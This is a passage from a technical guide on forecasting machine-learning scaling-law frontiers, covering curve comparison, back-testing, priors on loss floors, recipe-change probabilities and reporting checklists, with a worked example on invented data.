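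### 3. Fit several curves and show all that pass

The formula that predicts best on one dataset may not predict best on another. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) compared six formulas on nine datasets, predicting first the runs with the most compute and then those with the most data. Their own formula had the lowest error in all but two of the 18 tests, one on small language models and one on handwritten digits. The Chinchilla formula's typical error on the high-compute runs was about 2% on the original Chinchilla data but 10% on data from Porian and colleagues.

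Bryant and Liu also refitted each pair of formulas to 200 bootstrap samples and counted how often each formula won. They call all 16 wins statistically significant, but this test treats the samples as 200 separate experiments. Drawing 2,000 samples from the same data would make the wins look far more significant without adding any evidence.

If several curves pass, the simplest honest report shows them all. A forecaster can also weight each curve by the probability it gave to results left out of the fit. With two curves, if one gave those results three times the probability that the other did, three-quarters of the simulated forecasts come from it. The interval should then come from the mixture of simulated forecasts rather than from an average of the curves. If one curve predicts an error of 6% and the other 10%, their simple average is 8%, which neither predicts.

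These weights still reflect only accuracy near the data, and combining many fits of one formula doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues took the median of 100 bootstrap fits because individual fits to their roughly 100 runs were unstable. This steadied their forecasts, but all 100 curves had the same form, and the researchers remained unsure whether the result would hold at ten times the compute.

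Plotting the fitted curve's errors on the existing data is an easy extra check. If the curve runs below the data at both ends and above them in the middle, the trend's slope is probably changing. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such patterns before relying on the fit for a larger compute budget.

### 4. Hide the largest or latest models

A back-test should extrapolate as far as the real forecast does. If the target uses 100 times more compute than the largest existing model, the forecaster should hold out enough large models that some of them use 100 times more compute than any model in the fit. All runs with the same compute budget should be on the same side of the split, or the test partly measures interpolation. The report should then give the error at each extrapolation distance, because an average over all distances mostly reflects the short ones.

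It should also say what any interval around that error includes. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resamples the test results 10,000 times to give intervals for the errors of four fitted laws on larger training budgets. It states that these intervals leave out the effects of random seeds and of fitting the laws.

The back-test can also check any intervals that came with the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses neural networks to forecast benchmark accuracy from the start of a training run. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, or 74.6% for a simpler version. That is close, but it doesn't show that the intervals would be as reliable for a much larger model.

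Bryant and Liu suggest building the interval from held-out errors, a method called conformal prediction. With nine held-out errors, for example, a 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus the largest of the nine. The method needs no formula for the scatter, but it assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as the nine, and this assumption fails for a target ten times further away.

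### 5. Put an explicit prior on the floor or ceiling

Leaving the floor out of the formula amounts to being certain that it is zero. When the data can't determine the floor, it is better to give a range of plausible values, with probabilities and reasons. For an image test, checking the labels could supply the reasons.

Bayesian methods combine such a prior with the data. They usually draw many curves at random, favouring those that are plausible under the prior and fit the observations. The spread of these curves beyond the data gives the interval. If the data contain little information about the floor, its estimate stays close to the prior, so the report should show how the forecast changes under a different prior.

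*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict the hidden ends of 1.6 million artificial curves, which represent its prior. Some of these curves fall smoothly, some bend, and some rise for a while before falling again. Given the start of a real curve, the network outputs a probability distribution for the rest in one pass. On 72 image-classification curves, its typical error was about 3%, compared with 4% for the best conventional fit. On average, it also assigned the actual results a higher probability than the other Bayesian methods did. Simpler methods did better on some simple curves, such as those for machine translation.

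When the visible part of a curve is falling, the prior deliberately includes no artificial examples that bend later. Lee and colleagues explain that almost anything could happen after the data end, and that allowing for it would make the intervals excessively wide. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but the intervals then depend on the assumption that no new bend is coming. Their one clear failure was on a curve that rose in the hidden part after falling in the visible part.

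### 6. Give separately the chance that a new recipe moves the frontier

Any fitted curve describes a particular recipe or mix of recipes. A company about to scale up its own recipe needs a forecast that assumes the recipe stays the same. Someone forecasting the best model of 2028 also needs the probability that this assumption fails. Combining the forecast and that probability into one wide interval serves neither reader well.

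Recipe changes can also make results worse than forecast. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which the best 5% of documents supplied 80% of the tokens, so the models saw those documents about 16 times. A power law fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters was too optimistic for larger ones. With data quality and repetition added, the formula predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 1%. Forecasters can therefore include some recipe changes as inputs if they measure them.

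For the rest, the forecaster has to estimate a probability from past changes. That estimate is rough because there have been few large changes, and their timing was hard to foresee. But stating a probability, such as 25%, is still more useful than giving none, because readers tend to take a missing probability as zero.

### Estimating the upper edge

The six steps apply to any curve, but anyone forecasting a frontier also has to define it. Zhang and colleagues used a high quantile of the scores at each budget rather than the best score, partly because the best score rises with the number of attempts and with luck, as explained in the first section.

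Economists who study the efficiency of firms use stochastic frontier analysis. Applied to models, it says

score = f(compute) + luck − inefficiency

where luck can be positive or negative but inefficiency is never below zero. If inefficiency follows half of a normal distribution with a scale of 5 points, the average model is 4 points below the frontier. The method separates the two terms by their asymmetry, since only inefficiency produces a longer tail of low scores. Training on test questions can create a long tail of high scores instead. The usual estimate of inefficiency is then zero, and the "frontier" is just the average line.

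Extreme-value methods use only the best results and estimate the limit they are approaching. Lourie and colleagues did this for random searches over training settings. Near the best settings, loss rises roughly quadratically in γ directions, where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. After M tries, the gap between the best result and the limit shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of tries therefore cuts the gap to a quarter if γ is 1, but only to about 71% if γ is 4. Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow.

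| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample maximum | The best score so far | Little luck, and similar numbers of attempts at every budget | Moves when people try more often |
| Stochastic frontier | The score of an efficient developer with average luck | Known shapes for luck and inefficiency | Test contamination reverses the asymmetry |
| Extreme values | The best attainable score | Many comparable, independent attempts and a finite limit | Too few attempts near the limit |

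The extreme-value method seems the best choice for one laboratory's random search. Published models are harder to analyze, because developers don't choose their settings at random from a common list or publish their failures. For these models, estimating a high quantile and resampling by model family is probably safer than estimating the limit.

### Two tests with unresolved floors

Two 2026 tests of extrapolation, described in the first section, seem to have opposite results. Lourie and colleagues saw separate fits diverge because their floors differed, while the curve in *Predict before you train* predicted five much larger training runs to within 1%.

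The two results are more compatible than they appear. Lourie and colleagues also had a well-tuned curve that extended accurately from 34 million parameters to 268 million, which took about 62 times more compute because they increased data and parameters together. The extrapolation became less reliable beyond that range.

The particle-physics study didn't determine its floor either. The data were consistent with any value from zero to about 0.2, and the forecasts used a value near zero. A rough calculation shows why this did little harm. If curves with floors of 0 and 0.2 have the same height and slope in the middle of the data, they differ by less than 1% at the largest test model, which saw about 50 times as many examples as a model in the middle. At a million times as many, the part of the loss that depends on data would be about 0.41 without the floor and 0.46 with it.

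A forecast accurate to within 1% is also less impressive when the loss barely changes. The loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest test model to the largest, and the biggest forecast error was 0.66%, about a fifth of that fall.

The test also provides little evidence about the compute-optimal frontier. By the fitted formula, the best model for one pass over the full dataset would have had at most about 100,000 parameters, fewer than any model in the study. The five test models had 16 million to 397 million. The study therefore confirmed that the formula predicts the loss of a model with a given size and amount of data, but it didn't test which model is best.

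### What published fits leave out

Readers can often check none of this, because the papers don't give enough detail. Li and colleagues counted what 51 scaling-law papers reported.

| Reported | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| How the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
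| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed didn't report a meaningful check of the fitted law. Most of those that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50. They found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a law can be trusted.

Their checklist covers the formula and its variables, the training runs, the results taken from them, and the fitting procedure, which can change the answer. When Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data starting from the published coefficients, the program returned almost the same coefficients, but a search from 4,500 starting points found different ones that fit the data better. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), another survey, also warns that the starting values, the optimizer and the validation method can change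 a study's conclusions.

These checklists mainly help others reproduce a fit. Readers of a forecast also need to know the target, how far it lies beyond the data, and what could shift the curve before anyone reaches that target.

### A worked report on invented data

Suppose that six developers each trained and tuned image classifiers at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Their average errors were 40.0%, 30.6%, 23.9%, 19.2% and 15.9%, which match the frontier in the first section. We want to predict the error a seventh developer would reach with 10^24 FLOP two years from now.

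The observed models have 91 million to 9.1 billion parameters, and all use 20 tokens per parameter. The target has the same ratio but 91 billion parameters, so it lies outside the hull of the observed data, and its compute budget is a hundred times the largest observed. To back-test, the forecaster fits three curves to the results at the three smallest budgets and predicts the results at the two largest. The forecaster then refits the three curves to all the data and extends them to the target.

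| Curve | Miss at 10 times the compute | Miss at 100 times | Forecast for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 4.1% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Power law with a floor | 0.4% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| Parabola on log axes | 0.7% | 2.4% | 11.7% |

The misses are percentages of the actual error, and every prediction was too low. The plain power law fails the 5% tolerance set in advance. The parabola passes, but it predicts that error will rise again beyond about 10^29 FLOP, so it is only a check on the floor curve at this distance.

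Forecasts also differ between developers. With the floor held at 8%, separate fits for six developers give 11.0%, 11.4%, 11.7%, 12.0%, 12.4% and 12.9%, with a mean of 11.9% and a standard deviation of 0.69 points. The 90% prediction interval for a seventh developer is 11.9% plus or minus 2.015 × 0.69 × sqrt(1 + 1/6), or about 10.4% to 13.4%.

That interval treats the floor as known. Suppose that a check of the labels supports these probabilities:

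| Floor | Probability | Forecast for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 20% | 11.3% |
| 8% | 40% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 12.7% |
| 12% | 10% | 13.6% |

Mixing the five forecasts in these proportions, each with the same scatter between developers, widens the 90% interval to about 10–14%. A full Bayesian fit would also update the probabilities using the data and probably narrow the interval a little.

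Finally, suppose that in one of the last four two-year periods, a new recipe cut the compute needed by at least a factor of ten. The forecaster therefore puts the chance of another such recipe in the next two years at 25%. A tenfold saving would lower the central forecast from 11.9% to 10.8% if the floor stayed at 8%.

The report's main statement would then read: "With current recipes, a new developer using 10^24 FLOP would reach an error of about 12%, with a 90% prediction interval of 10% to 14%. There is a 25% chance that a new recipe cuts the compute needed for a given error at least tenfold before then, which would lower the central forecast to about 11% or less."

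The curve with a floor from the first section, which produced the averages, gives 11.9% at this budget. The usual 95% interval around the straight line, 8.4% to 11.4%, does not contain this value. The wider interval does, but partly because the invented prior was centered on the true floor. With a prior centered on 2%, the forecast would have been too low again.

### A short template

- Target: [measure] for [known or new developer] at [compute, data and date].
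- Observed range: [lowest to highest value of each input and score]. The target is [inside or outside] the convex hull and [number] times beyond the largest [input].
- Data: [number] models from [number] families, with resampling by [family or paper].
- Edge: [sample maximum, quantile, stochastic frontier or extreme-value estimate].
- Curves: [each formula, its forecast and its weight, including those that failed].
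- Back-test: [error at each distance], with [largest or latest] models hidden.
- Floor or ceiling: [values, probabilities and reasons].
- Forecast with current recipes: [central value and prediction interval].
- New recipe: [probability by the target date], worth [factor] in compute, with [effect on the forecast].
- Left out: [seeds, test contamination, later bends or anything else the interval does not cover].
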